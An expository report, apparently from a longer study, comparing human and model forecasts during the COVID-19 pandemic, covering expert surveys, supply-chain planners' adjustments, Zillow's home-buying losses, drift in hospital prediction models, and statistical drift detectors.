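*An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) describes 13 surveys of experts in modelling infectious disease, run between 18 February and 11 May 2020. The surveys began before any large modelling effort was public in the United States. Forty-one experts took part, about 19 in a typical week. The researchers averaged the experts' probabilities with equal weight. They scored forecasts by the logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome, so anyone who had ruled that outcome out got the worst possible score.

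Each week the experts predicted how many cases the country would have reported by the end of that week. In the first four surveys, their combined central forecast was 51% too low on average. In the other nine, the average difference was 2.5%, though overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out in that figure. From 9 March the experts received weekly feedback on their earlier predictions, which may have helped them.

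The experts did better at judging how serious the epidemic would become. In mid-March, when fewer than 100 Americans had died, their combined forecast gave a 66% chance of more than 100,000 deaths by the end of the year. IHME's first model, released later that month, projected about 81,000 by August. The experts' central forecasts, from 150,000 to just over 250,000, were still well below the 336,802 deaths reported by the end of December. Their ranges included that number in all five surveys that asked about it, but the ranges were wide, with lower ends as low as 6,000 and upper ends as high as 1.7 million.

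Averaging the experts' forecasts was safer than relying on any one expert. The combined forecast ranked in the top half of all forecasts on 36 of 44 questions. In the first five surveys, the typical expert's case forecast scored worse than a benchmark that gave equal probability to every value between the experts' lowest and highest. Giving more weight to experts with better records didn't significantly improve the combined forecast, because the same experts didn't do well every week.

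Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, surveyed 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public, nearly all between 7 and 12 April 2020. They asked each person for four predictions for the end of the year, each with a range the person thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer.

| | Experts | Public | Outcome |
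|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast of UK deaths | 30,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 |
| Median forecast of UK infections | 4 million | 250,000 | about 6.4 million |
| Median forecast of deaths per 1,000 UK infections | 9.5 | 40 | about 11.8 |
| Share of people whose range contained the number of UK deaths | 36% | 10% | 75% if well judged |

The experts estimated fairly closely how deadly the virus was, probably because many had seen early estimates. They predicted the number of deaths much less accurately, since it also depended on what the government and the public would do over the next nine months. Among the quarter of the public who scored best on a numeracy test, only 16% gave a range that contained the number of deaths. Another British survey, *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic*, found in March 2020 that health workers predicted better than other people but also underestimated the pandemic.

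Recchia and colleagues did not test a model on the same questions, so their survey can't show whether people forecast better or worse than a model. They recruited the experts through social media, and only 19 of the 140 were epidemiologists. They also asked for a best guess before the range, which tends to keep ranges close to the guess. Even so, being right 36% of the time when claiming to be 75% sure shows serious overconfidence.

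The American modellers had similar trouble. Recchia and colleagues note that in mid-March the modellers' combined 80% range for cases by 29 March was 10,500 to 81,500. The actual count was 139,061, higher than 15 of the 18 experts had considered possible.

### Cases and deaths in Germany and Poland

*Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2022) tested human forecasts against working models. It collected forecasts from 32 people over 21 weeks, from 12 October 2020 to 1 March 2021. Just over half called themselves experts. Participants used a web page that showed past numbers and other COVID-19 data to set a central forecast and a range for each of the next four weeks.

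The researchers averaged these forecasts and compared the result with the combined forecast of the other models in the German and Polish Forecast Hub, which numbered about five on average. For cases two weeks ahead, the people's average penalty was 11% lower than the models'. For deaths, which the researchers scored only from mid-December, it was 26% higher.

Neither the human forecasters nor the models predicted that cases in Germany would stop rising in November, after a partial lockdown began, and both forecast too many cases. The human forecasters were the first to adjust to the new trend, and the combined models were the last. In January, when German deaths didn't fall as soon as expected, the human forecasters overcorrected and predicted too many deaths for several weeks.

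The researchers suggest that people find it hard to judge how cases translate into later deaths, while a model can calculate the delay. Their results only partly support this. They built a model that multiplied recent cases by a death rate and allowed for the delay. It scored 1.22, barely better than the people and worse than the Hub's combined forecast. Information about cases clearly helped, since another model that ignored cases and projected deaths from earlier deaths did worse still, at 1.79.

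People's forecast ranges for case numbers were much too narrow. Their combined 90% ranges contained the true number only 55% of the time two weeks ahead and 38% of the time four weeks ahead. They hardly widened their ranges for the later weeks, although more could change by then.

The method of combining forecasts may have made this worse. Suppose one person expects 10,000 to 20,000 cases and another 40,000 to 50,000. Averaging their probabilities, as McAndrew and Reich did, gives a forecast running from 10,000 to 50,000. Bosse and colleagues averaged the ends of the ranges, which gives 25,000 to 35,000 and hides the disagreement. Averaging probabilities may be one reason the American experts' combined 90% ranges for cases contained the true number in all 13 weeks. McAndrew and Reich thought those ranges were perhaps too broad.

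The German and Polish result is also based on very few people. A typical forecast combined predictions from six participants, most of whom contributed only once. The two who took part every week co-wrote the study.

### A different result in Britain

Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2024), in *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, repeated the test with 90 participants between 24 May and 16 August 2021. The Delta variant was spreading, the government was lifting restrictions, and reported cases peaked in mid-July. This time participants could either predict cases and deaths directly or predict the reproduction number (the average number of people each infected person infects) and have software calculate cases and deaths from it.

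The table shows the average penalty for people's two-week-ahead forecasts divided by the average penalty for the combined Hub forecast. A figure below 1 means people did better.

| People's forecasts | Cases | Cases, log scale | Deaths | Deaths, log scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany and Poland, direct | 0.89 | – | 1.26 | – |
| UK, direct | 1.03 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| UK, through the reproduction number | 1.20 | 0.93 | 2.10 | 1.98 |

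On the log scale, predicting half the true number receives the same penalty whether the true number is 10,000 or 100,000. On the ordinary scale, the weeks around the July peak dominate the average score because the errors are largest then. The Hub's forecasts tended to be lower than the people's, so they overshot less after the peak but predicted the rise less well. Whether people or models forecast cases better therefore depends on which error matters more to whoever uses the forecast.

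People's direct forecasts were also slightly better than the Hub's for deaths, the reverse of the German and Polish result. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* oversimplifies when it says that both studies found people worse than models at predicting deaths. However, the British study covers only 13 weekly forecasts, made during a steady rise in deaths that was fairly easy to predict. The Hub's forecast also included the participants' combined forecast as one of its roughly ten contributors, which would make the two look more alike. The direct forecasts were still overconfident, as their 90% ranges contained only 69% of the case numbers, the same share as the Hub's.

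### Adding people to the models

*Chimeric forecasting* combined forecasts from people and models in six monthly rounds from January to June 2021. The people came from Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, two websites where members make forecasts and see how accurate they were. Adding forecasts from nearly 400 of them to those from 46 models generally improved predictions of US cases, but did not reliably improve predictions of deaths. In Germany and Poland, adding people's forecasts to the Hub had also improved predictions of cases, but mostly worsened predictions of deaths.

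*Aggregating human judgment probabilistic predictions of COVID-19 transmission, burden, and preventative measures* (Codi, Luk and colleagues, 2022) measured only how far the central forecasts missed in the same six rounds. For cases, people missed by 33.5% on average and models by 32.8%. For deaths, people missed by 7% on average and models by 10%. These results don't contradict the other study, which also scored the ranges. Both studies cover just six predictions of each number, made while the epidemic was generally declining. People missed by 57% on average when they predicted the spread of new variants, for which they had few figures to go on.

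Keeping people involved was also hard. In *Chimeric forecasting*, 71% of the possible human forecasts were missing at the models' deadline, compared with 34% of the models' forecasts. The British researchers offered prizes and sent weekly reminders, but a typical participant forecast only once. The Hubs, meanwhile, collected model forecasts for almost three years.

### Planners' adjustments in supply chains

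Companies can score planners without recruiting anyone, because planners already change forecasts as part of their job. Suppose the software predicts sales of 1,000 tins of soup, a planner lowers that to 700, and the shop sells 650. The adjustment reduces the error from 350 tins to 50. Companies call this improvement forecast value added. They can calculate it only if they save the software's original forecast.

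Before the pandemic, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009) examined more than 60,000 forecasts at four companies. At three of them, people's adjustments to the forecasts improved accuracy on average. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often made forecasts less accurate. Raising a forecast was much less likely to help than lowering it.

Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, found a similar pattern in about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically helped for only slightly more than half of the products. Lowering a forecast usually improved it, especially if the change was large. KLU's *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI* describes an analysis of 30 million forecasts from a European grocery retailer and its software supplier. On average, planners' changes did not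 improve accuracy, and the researchers attributed some of the errors to optimism.

Companies and researchers have published very little that compares planners' adjusted forecasts from 2020 to 2022 with the numbers the software would have used. e2open (2021), which sells supply-chain software, reported that artificial intelligence and real-time data had cut forecast errors for consumer goods by 32%, but that figure doesn't measure what planners contributed. In IBF's *How A Global Manufacturer Quickly Regained Forecast Accuracy After COVID-19* (2021), the toolmaker Hilti credits a central forecasting team and closer collaboration for the recovery, but forecasts could also have improved in 2021 because demand became steadier.

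The older findings are only a rough guide to 2020. A baker facing panic buying had to raise the forecast and then lower it sharply. Planners usually do worst when raising forecasts, while sharp reductions usually help. But planners in ordinary years often raise forecasts out of optimism, and in March 2020 they had the evidence of empty shelves. They may have raised forecasts more accurately than usual, but nobody can check this without the software's original numbers.

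*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, a large field experiment, found that more accurate forecasts do not necessarily lead to higher profits. One possible reason is that errors in one direction can cost a company more than errors in the other, as with DoorDash's forecasts.

### Better information, or a slow model?

People might beat a model because they have information the model lacks, or just because it adapts slowly to new data. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance*, about research at a car-parts retailer, mentions both possibilities. If the model adapts slowly, a company can refit it more often and may not need anyone to correct it, but refitting can't supply information that only people have.

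*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* reports that managers at a large retailer improved on a model when it had little past data or when conditions were uncertain, and did harm when they gave in to pressure from others. The managers may have helped because the model was weak with little data, because they knew why conditions were changing, or both.

The German forecasts are more informative. The participants could read about the lockdown, so if that gave them their advantage, they should have predicted the fall in cases before it showed in the data. They didn't, although they adjusted faster afterwards. That fits the slow-model explanation better. But one of the researchers' models, which re-estimated the virus's spread every week from daily data, scored 1.40 on cases, much worse than the participants. It had projected the latest growth rate forward and badly overshot the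 peak. The participants may have done better partly because they were less ready to assume that rapid growth would continue.

The analysis of 147,000 forecasts found only weak evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacked. They seemed to respond to irrelevant cues instead. The winners of the 2021 electricity contest, who had no outside information, also did slightly worse by adjusting their forecasts by hand. But adding the date of the French lockdown improved even a fast-adapting electricity model.

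The British epidemic study comes closest to separating the two explanations. When people predicted the reproduction number, the software calculated deaths from the ratio of deaths to reported cases over the previous four weeks, and kept that ratio fixed for the next four. Vaccination, new variants and a shift towards younger patients were changing the ratio. People's direct forecasts of deaths scored 0.89, while those calculated by the software scored 2.10. Most participants who used both methods also did worse on deaths with the software. For cases, where they could preview the software's result, most did about equally well with either method.

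This suggests that the slow-updating part of the model caused much of the error. The evidence isn't conclusive, because participants couldn't see the deaths that their reproduction numbers implied or correct the ratio. The software may have prevented them from using what they knew about vaccination. Bosse and colleagues suggest feeding people's case forecasts into the death model, which would show how much of the error came from that model.

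A fuller test would compare four forecasts of the same weeks: one from the existing model, one from the same model refitted every day, one from people who see only the model's data, and one from people who also follow the news. If the refitted model did as well as the people who followed the news, the original model's only problem was that it was updated too slowly. If the people who followed the news beat both the refitted model and the people who didn't, the news gave them useful information.

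*Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and Seifert, 2023) reports a field experiment in retail on when human intervention improves predictions, so companies can run such experiments during normal business. To learn about a sudden shock, a company would need to have the experiment running before the shock began, because the refitted model would soon have enough new data to catch up.

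## 2021: Zillow's home-price forecasts and the losses that exposed them

Planners usually do worst when they raise a forecast, and managers at the US property company Zillow appear to have done so on a large scale in 2021. Zillow was buying homes to resell, and former employees say it offered more than its software and pricing staff estimated the homes were worth. In November it announced that it would close that business and cut a quarter of the company's jobs. Some people blamed a model broken by the pandemic. *Price Prediction Turns Perilous*, for example, reports that COVID-19 confounded the company's predictions.

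### A 2% margin on a price months away

Zillow runs the most visited property website in the United States and publishes the Zestimate, a software estimate of what a home is worth. In 2018 it began making cash offers for homes, planning to do minor repairs and resell the homes quickly. Companies that do this call themselves iBuyers.

*Order* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2022), from a lawsuit by Zillow's shareholders, describes how the company calculated an offer for a home. A pricing expert adjusted the Zestimate, and other models then predicted how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change in the meantime. Parker and Putzier (2021) reported in the Wall Street Journal investigation *What Went Wrong With Zillow* that more than 100 analysts checked the software's figures against sales of similar homes.

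On Zillow's earnings call of 2 November 2021, chief executive Rich Barton said the business had depended on forecasting home prices accurately three to six months ahead. The company aimed to keep its average profit or loss within 2% of the sale price.

Suppose the models predict that a house will resell for $400,000. Repairs, upkeep and selling costs will come to $30,000, and the company wants a 2% profit of $8,000, so it offers $362,000. If the house sells for $392,000, only 2% less than predicted, the company makes no profit. If it sells for $380,000, the company loses $12,000.

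Delays are expensive too. The shareholders' *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022) quotes a Business Insider report in which an employee put the cost of holding a home at about $225 a day. At that rate, a five-week delay would use up nearly all of the $8,000.

### From a pause to 9,680 homes in a quarter

Zillow paused its buying in early 2020, soon after the pandemic began. Homes take months to resell, so Zillow, like the lenders who tightened credit that spring, was very unlikely to have been reacting to measured errors. It was buying again by the end of the year, and prices then rose faster than its models predicted. The table uses figures from the complaint and Zillow's reports. Returns are averages for the homes Zillow sold in each quarter, before interest, as a percentage of revenue.

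| Quarter | Homes bought | Return on homes sold |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2020 | 1,789 | +6.7% |
| January–March 2021 | 1,856 | +5.5% |
| April–June 2021 | 3,805 | +5.8% |
| July–September 2021 | 9,680 | – |
| October–December 2021 | 8,594 | −6.2% |

For three quarters, the return was well above the 2% limit. Zillow made money, but the high return was also a sign that its offers were too low. It was buying fewer homes than planned and falling behind Opendoor, the largest iBuyer. Barton had set a target of 5,000 homes a month by 2024. Allen Parker, the chief financial officer, later told investors that the forecasts had not kept up with rising prices and that Zillow had decided after the first quarter to buy faster.

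Prices rose much more slowly in the second half of the year. Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow sold only 3,032 homes in the third quarter, less than a third of the number it bought. On 17 October, Bloomberg reported that Zillow had stopped making new offers for the rest of the year. The company blamed a backlog of repairs. Two weeks later, it was trying to sell about 7,000 homes to investors for roughly $2.8 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021).

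On 2 November, Zillow (2021) announced the closure. It reduced the stated value of its homes by $304 million, said it expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million, and planned to cut about 25% of its workforce, or roughly 2,000 people. It had kept buying homes after the October pause because it had already signed contracts for thousands more.

The losses were smaller than the company had feared. In its February 2022 shareholder letter, Zillow reported write-downs of $405 million for the two quarters. Zillow had sold 8,353 homes in the last quarter and still owned about 10,000. The division that included home buying lost $881 million before tax in 2021.

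### What people did to the offers

The Wall Street Journal's sources described an internal plan called Project Ketchup, which employees understood as a pun on catching up with Opendoor. Zillow had programmed its system to add money to the analysts' prices automatically. One addition, the "gross pricing overlay", could raise an offer by up to 7%. Analysts found that the system routinely overrode their prices.

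The complaint gives more detail from unnamed former employees. One, whose team forecast home purchases, said the first overlay was added around the end of May and raised offers by about 4% on average, and that the total increase was 7% to 8% by July. A former pricing analyst said he could change other figures in his spreadsheet but not the add-on. He said he once priced a home at $800,000 and saw the system add $75,000. He also said that about 10% of offers had an add-on at first, and 90% by September.

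In February 2021, Zillow stopped involving pricing experts in its initial offers for some homes and began using the Zestimate itself as the offer. About 900,000 homes were eligible.

Much of this evidence comes from people who are suing Zillow, or from former employees who may have grievances. The Wall Street Journal's owner owns a competitor of Zillow, as the newspaper disclosed. In 2022 the judge let most of the lawsuit continue, but at that stage he had to assume that the allegations were true. Zillow's *Appendix* (2026) to a Supreme Court petition reprints a 2025 appeal ruling that let the shareholders sue as a group. According to that ruling, Zillow argued that it had not revealed its "manual overlays" until after it announced the closure. This argument suggests that Zillow doesn't dispute that the overlays existed, but neither ruling decided whether they caused the losses.

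It is also unclear how much of each add-on was human judgment. The pricing analyst believed the add-ons reflected the prices the machine-learning team expected in 60 to 90 days, in which case they were partly another forecast. The employee from the forecasting team said Zillow had put them on top of its algorithms without changing the algorithms. Managers may have decided how aggressively to bid and let the software set the amount for each home. Either way, managers chose to pay more, and the analysts who checked individual homes could not reverse that decision.

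### A correction that arrived late

Raising offers was reasonable at first. With a return of 5.5%, Zillow could have paid about 4% more and kept roughly 1.5%, which was within its limit. Even paying 7.5% more would have lost only about 2%, as long as prices kept exceeding the forecasts by as much as before.

But Zillow had bought many of the homes behind those returns months earlier. The homes it bought in summer would sell in autumn or winter, when prices were rising more slowly. The bakery had the same problem after the panic buying, but Zillow's mistake took months to show, and the company bought thousands more homes in the meantime.

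Between the second and fourth quarters, the return fell by 12 percentage points. If the add-ons averaged 7% to 8%, they could account for more than half of the drop. The slowdown, the repair delays and the hurry to sell would account for the rest. By this estimate, the homes sold in the fourth quarter might have made a small profit without the add-ons.

The estimate is rough, because the 7% to 8% figure is one former employee's recollection. Zillow had also updated the Zestimate in June to react faster to market trends, which may have raised offers further while prices were climbing. With lower offers, Zillow would also have bought fewer homes, and probably different ones.

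Buying fewer homes would, on its own, have reduced Zillow's losses. The company lost an average of $24,738 on each home it sold in the last quarter of 2021, or about $207 million in total. At the first quarter's pace of 1,965 sales, the same loss per home would have totaled about $49 million.

The employee from the forecasting team thought Project Ketchup had informally ended around August, once Zillow was on track to meet its target for the year. He did not think the company had removed the overlay at that point. The analyst said add-ons continued until November.

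Pricing staff had been objecting for months, and the analyst dated the larger add-ons to April and May. Zillow was still selling homes at a healthy profit then, so managers had some reason to dismiss the complaints. The analyst also reviewed homes that had failed to sell after 60 or 90 days, and said he always found that the add-on had made the price too high. Unsold homes are the ones most likely to be overpriced, so his review is limited evidence. He also had a personal reason to dislike the add-ons, because they hurt his accuracy ratings.

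### Sellers, rivals and an unpredictable market

A commentary in GeekWire suggests that Zillow overpaid because homeowners tend to refuse offers that are too low and accept those that are too high. This explanation does not depend on anything managers did. Suppose 100 houses are each worth $400,000, and a model values half of them at $380,000 and half at $420,000. Its average error is zero. If the company offers those amounts and owners know what their homes are worth, it buys only the 50 overvalued houses and overpays by $20,000 on each. A test on past sales would not reveal the problem, because it would include all 100 houses.

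Zillow was exposed to this problem. Zillow's *Form 10-K* for 2021 gives the Zestimate's median error as 7.26% for homes that were not for sale, so half of those estimates were off by more than that. Pricing experts and inspections presumably caught some of these errors. Barton said that only about 10% of serious sellers who asked for an offer ended up selling to Zillow, so sellers could have accepted mainly the offers that were too high.

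But sellers had the same choice in early 2021, when Zillow was making more money than it intended, so their choices alone can't explain why profits turned into losses within months. The problem may have got worse in the autumn, when competitors became more cautious and Zillow was more likely to be the highest bidder.

Barton blamed the market, saying that Zillow had missed price changes in both directions by more than it had thought possible and that it would be naive to expect no more such shocks. Forecasters did disagree that autumn. Fortune (2021) reported on 11 October that the data company CoreLogic expected US home prices to rise just 2.2% over the next twelve months. Eight days later, Zillow's October 2021 market report raised its forecast to 13.6%. These are national forecasts for a whole year, so they don't show whether Zillow's offers for particular homes were too high. But when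 forecasts differed this much, keeping errors within 2% was an ambitious aim.

Opendoor and a smaller iBuyer, Offerpad, were buying in the same market and stayed in business. Both reported record third-quarter revenue, though both lost money. Mike DelPrete, a property-technology specialist at the University of Colorado Boulder, analysed sales in Phoenix, one of the biggest iBuyer markets. He found that by September Zillow's competitors had started reducing their purchases and prices, while Zillow was still paying $65,000 more than the median home price.

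Zillow's own median purchase price there had risen from $351,000 in May to $475,000. A 35% increase in four months is too large to come from rising prices alone, so Zillow must also have been buying more expensive homes. An October analysis by KeyBanc, an investment bank, is more direct evidence that Zillow overpaid. KeyBanc looked at hundreds of Zillow's listings across the country and found that two thirds had asking prices below what Zillow had paid, by an average of 4.5%.

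The rivals' results suggest that an iBuyer could get through the slowdown without closing. They don't measure forecasting skill, because revenue depends on how many homes a company sells and the comparison covers only a few months. Opendoor said its model was designed to respond to changing prices, but it had an interest in saying so while a competitor was failing.

The push for growth also added to the repair backlog. According to Business Insider's sources, Zillow made its offers more attractive by deducting less for repairs, and then paid contractors less to do them. One contractor said Zillow paid $1.35 a foot for painting, compared with $2.25 from another iBuyer, Redfin. Some contractors stopped taking Zillow's jobs when it was buying more homes than ever and labour was scarce everywhere.

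The pandemic made prices rise unusually fast and made buyers care more about space, so Zillow's first forecasting error belongs with the failures of 2020. Managers noticed that error by early 2021, with the help of a profit limit they had set in advance. The losses came later, after they raised their offers on homes and the market slowed. No lockdown or new law marked the slowdown, so it was harder to notice than the shocks of 2020.

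Zillow's pricing staff also had less power than the nurses in Michigan, who could take their complaints to a committee with the authority to turn the alerts off. The former analyst said he told his manager about the add-ons but she never followed up. He and his colleagues also complained to the machine-learning team, which insisted the amounts were correct.

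## 2021 to 2026: errors found by later research, and detectors tested on pandemic data

At the University of Pennsylvania's health system, a model that predicts which cancer patients may soon die missed more of them in 2020 than it had before. Researchers found the decline afterwards in the hospital's records. There is no documented warning like the one at Zillow, where pricing staff objected to the company's offers months before the losses appeared.

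### Fewer prompts for cancer doctors

Cancer doctors don't always remember to ask patients what care they want near the end of life. In January 2019 Penn began using a model to remind them. On the Thursday before each appointment, software uses the patient's age, other illnesses and laboratory results to estimate their chance of dying within 180 days. *Oncologist phenotypes and associations with response to a machine learning-based intervention* explains that doctors get prompts, including text messages, only for patients whose estimate is above 10%.

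Parikh, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic*, studied 237,336 appointments at 18 Penn clinics. They treated March to May 2020 as a transition period and compared the months before it with the months after.

| | January 2019–February 2020 | June–December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Appointments flagged as high-risk | 35.0% | 28.2% |
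| Deaths flagged, using each patient's first appointment | 58.8% | 42.3% |
| Deaths flagged, using a random appointment | 71.5% | 59.8% |
| Appointments with no recent laboratory tests | 17.7% | 24.1% |
| Average predicted risk | 13.2% | 11.0% |
| Actual death rate within six months | 7.4% | 6.4% |

Before the pandemic, the model flagged about 59 of every 100 patients who died within six months, counting only flags at their first appointment. After the pandemic began, it flagged about 42 of every 100. Parikh said in KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money* (January 2025) that the model had failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation that a patient needed.

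The real fall may have been smaller than 16.5 percentage points. The researchers used only patients who appeared in one period and not the other, so the later group probably included many new patients with few test results on file at their first appointment. Picking a random appointment for each patient should reduce this problem, and with that method the fall was about 12 percentage points.

The likely cause is that patients had fewer blood tests. The model gave patients without recent tests an average risk of 1.5%, compared with 14.0% for those with tests. Before the pandemic, cancer patients without recent tests were presumably often doing well. But in 2020 some very sick patients might have skipped tests for fear of infection, or because their appointments were by video, as more than a quarter now were. The model would have scored them the same way as healthier patients without tests.

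Missing tests explain only part of the change. If tested patients had kept their old average risk of 16%, the larger share of untested patients would have lowered the overall average by about 0.9 percentage points, or about 40% of the actual fall. The rest came mostly from tested patients, whose average dropped to 14%. Some of that drop may have been correct, since fewer patients were dying.

### Why nobody complained

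KFF Health News says that a "routine tech checkup" revealed the problem, but gives no date for the checkup. Neither KFF Health News nor Parikh and colleagues mention a doctor's complaint or an automatic alarm. The researchers first published their results in March 2022, almost two years after the pandemic began.

Penn's doctors had little chance of noticing the problem. A doctor with 20 appointments a week would have received five or six prompts instead of seven, and a missing prompt looked the same as having a low-risk patient. At Michigan, by contrast, nurses had to respond to every extra sepsis alert. The deaths that could have exposed Penn's problem came up to six months later, in clinics where deaths are common.

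Standard accuracy checks wouldn't have helped much to detect the drift either. *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), the journal version of the study, reports that calibration and overall discrimination did not markedly decline.

The model looked about as accurate as before, but its fixed 10% cutoff missed more dying patients because predicted risks had fallen. If one patient's score falls from 11% to 9% and another's from 5% to 4%, their order is the same, so discrimination is unchanged, but the first patient's doctor no longer gets a prompt. Calibration changed little because actual deaths had also fallen. The average prediction was 1.8 times the death rate before the pandemic and 1.7 times after it began.

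If the model still ranked patients about as well, Penn could have lowered the cutoff until the model flagged 35% of appointments again. This would probably have recovered many of the missing prompts without retraining it.

There is no sign that Penn did this in 2020. The share of flagged appointments rose by about 0.8 percentage points a month from June, and scores were returning to normal by the end of the year. Parikh and colleagues attribute the recovery to patients resuming routine care. As with DoorDash's forecasts, it seems to have happened without an override.

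### Other declines found in old records

The US Veterans Health Administration uses a model that estimates every week how likely each of more than 5 million veterans is to die or go into hospital within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) checked the model's scores from 2016 to 2020. Among the tenth of veterans with the highest scores, the share who died or went into hospital fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. The researchers counted this as 18,288 more false positives.

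As with the invented clinic's pneumonia flags, most of that happened because the outcome became rarer. The share of veterans with either outcome fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, partly, it seems, because people stayed away from hospitals. The model flagged 48% of those veterans in both years. Given these figures, about 14.4% of flags would be correct in the second year, almost exactly what the researchers found. The model hadn't become much worse at finding the veterans at risk, although its predicted percentages for the highest-risk groups had become less accurate.

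*Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms*, a study of deaths after surgery, found a similar result. In the first wave, discrimination was almost unaffected, but the trade-off between catching deaths and raising false alarms got drastically worse. This is weaker evidence than Penn's because the study covered few patients from one hospital, and only about 1% of them died.

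Some hidden declines had causes other than the pandemic. In 2022 the health news site STAT and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology investigated how the performance of hospital models changes over time. They couldn't get the commercial models, so they built imitations from the inputs that two companies had published. *AI Gone Astray*, by Yang, Karstens and colleagues, describes the experiment. Using records of about 50,000 intensive-care patients in Boston, the team trained each model on 2008–2010 data to predict sepsis six hours ahead, then tested it on later years.

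| How often the model ranked patients correctly | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of Epic's inputs | 73% | 72% | 58% | 53% |
| The same, without diagnosis codes | 72% | 73% | 72% | 67% |
| Imitation of Dascena's inputs, mainly vital signs | 72% | 73% | 73% | 71% |

The first model ended up barely better than guessing, mainly because the hospital switched to a new system of diagnosis codes in October 2015. The model had been trained on the old codes and could not use the new ones. A simpler version of the model, a logistic regression, fell only from 71% to 63%.

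KFF Health News' *Warnings Over Falling Accuracy Of Health Care Algorithms* relays STAT's conclusion that such shifts could make AI do more harm than good in many hospitals. That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. Yang and colleagues say that their results don't directly reflect the commercial products, and that a real hospital might have retrained its model. Nobody at the Boston hospital was using these imitations, so the experiment doesn't show that staff there missed a failing model.

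The case is still useful because it is so unlike March 2020. The hospital's staff knew about the new codes because they had to enter them. To foresee the damage, someone would also have had to know that a sepsis model used the old ones. Halamka and Cerrato (2022) concluded in *Lessons Learned from Misaligned Algorithms* that clinicians and IT staff need to work together on such models.

### An alarm on forecast errors

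Could software have caught these declines sooner? One kind of drift detector uses a control limit, which is a line that errors should rarely cross in normal times. An operator sets it up like this:

1. Record the model's error every day during a normal period.
2. Calculate the average error and its standard deviation, which measures how much the daily errors vary.
3. Add three standard deviations to the average. This is the limit.
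4. Raise an alarm on any day when the error is above it.

Suppose an electricity forecast has an average daily error of 1.4% with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The limit is 1.4 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.9%. If a lockdown pushes the error to 4.8%, the alarm goes off on the first day. The two error figures are close to the French model's before and during the first lockdown, but the standard deviation is invented.

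If daily errors follow a bell curve, this limit produces a false alarm about once every two years. Real errors don't fit the curve as well, because storms and holidays cause clusters of large errors. If 1% of ordinary days exceed the limit, the operator gets three or four false alarms a year.

A sudden shock is easier to detect than a smaller, lasting rise in error. Suppose the average error settles at 1.9%. The error on a typical day would still be well below the limit, and it would take about 44 days on average for a daily error to cross it. The operator could instead watch the average of the last 25 days, which varies much less. If errors on different days are independent, the standard deviation of that average is only 0.1 percentage points, so its limit can be 1.7%.

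| Change in the average error | Limit on single days | Limit on the 25-day average |
|---|---|---|
| From 1.4% to 4.8% | first day | third day |
| From 1.4% to 1.9% | about 44 days | about 16 days |

The 25-day average takes two days longer to detect a lockdown but detects a small, lasting decline much sooner. An operator can run both, but this produces more false alarms.

All this requires outcomes to be known quickly. At Penn, a limit on prediction errors could not have triggered an alarm about June's appointments until some of the 180 days had passed, and the full results weren't due until December. But the hospital could have set an alarm for unusual changes in the share of appointments flagged. With about 10,000 appointments a month, chance alone would move that share by about half a percentage point. The fall of almost 7 points would have crossed a limit of three standard deviations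 even if ordinary months varied four times as much.

A simple chart could probably have revealed the change in the summer of 2020. But it might also have raised an alarm too early, because the share had been falling by about a quarter of a percentage point each month before the pandemic, enough to cross a tight limit within a year. Staff might have learned to ignore the chart by March 2020. The alarm also wouldn't have shown whether the patients were healthier or the model was missing more of them.

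### A test on this week's inputs

The other common kind of detector compares recent inputs with those from a reference period, so it doesn't need outcomes. For example, one input to Penn's model is whether a patient has had recent tests. If 177 of 1,000 patients in the reference sample had none, and 241 of 1,000 had none this week, the software checks whether chance could explain the difference. It pools all 2,000 records, splits them at random into two groups of 1,000, and measures the gap between the groups, repeating this many times. Only about one in 2,000 random splits would produce a gap as large as the real one, so the software raises an alarm.

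That proportion of shuffles is the p-value, and a common rule is to raise an alarm when it is below 0.05. The p-value depends heavily on sample size. If each group had 100 patients, with 18 lacking tests in one group and 24 in the other, more than a third of the shuffles would produce a gap at least as large, so there would be no alarm.

Real models have dozens of inputs. If a hospital tested 14 unrelated inputs separately every week, it would have about a 50% chance of at least one false alarm in any ordinary week. Researchers therefore often use a single test for all the inputs together. A popular one, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), starts from a function k that scores how similar two records are:

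MMD² = average k(r, r′) + average k(n, n′) − 2 × average k(r, n)

Here r and r′ are records from the reference period, and n and n′ are new ones. If nothing has changed, new records resemble reference records as much as they resemble each other, and the result is close to zero. The software then shuffles the records to find out how large the result could be by chance.

### Chest X-rays as COVID-19 arrived

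Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tried such tests on 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital group in Mississauga, Ontario, taken between 2016 and 2020. Their model looked for 14 findings, such as pneumonia. They compared four ways of watching it:

- tracking its accuracy
- testing the images, after a program had compressed each one into 512 numbers
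- testing the model's 14 predictions for each image
- testing the images and predictions together

For the pandemic, the researchers drew 500 images from one 30-day window and 500 from a later one, with a 30-day gap between them, and moved both windows forward in time. When too few patients came in, they lengthened the window until they had enough.

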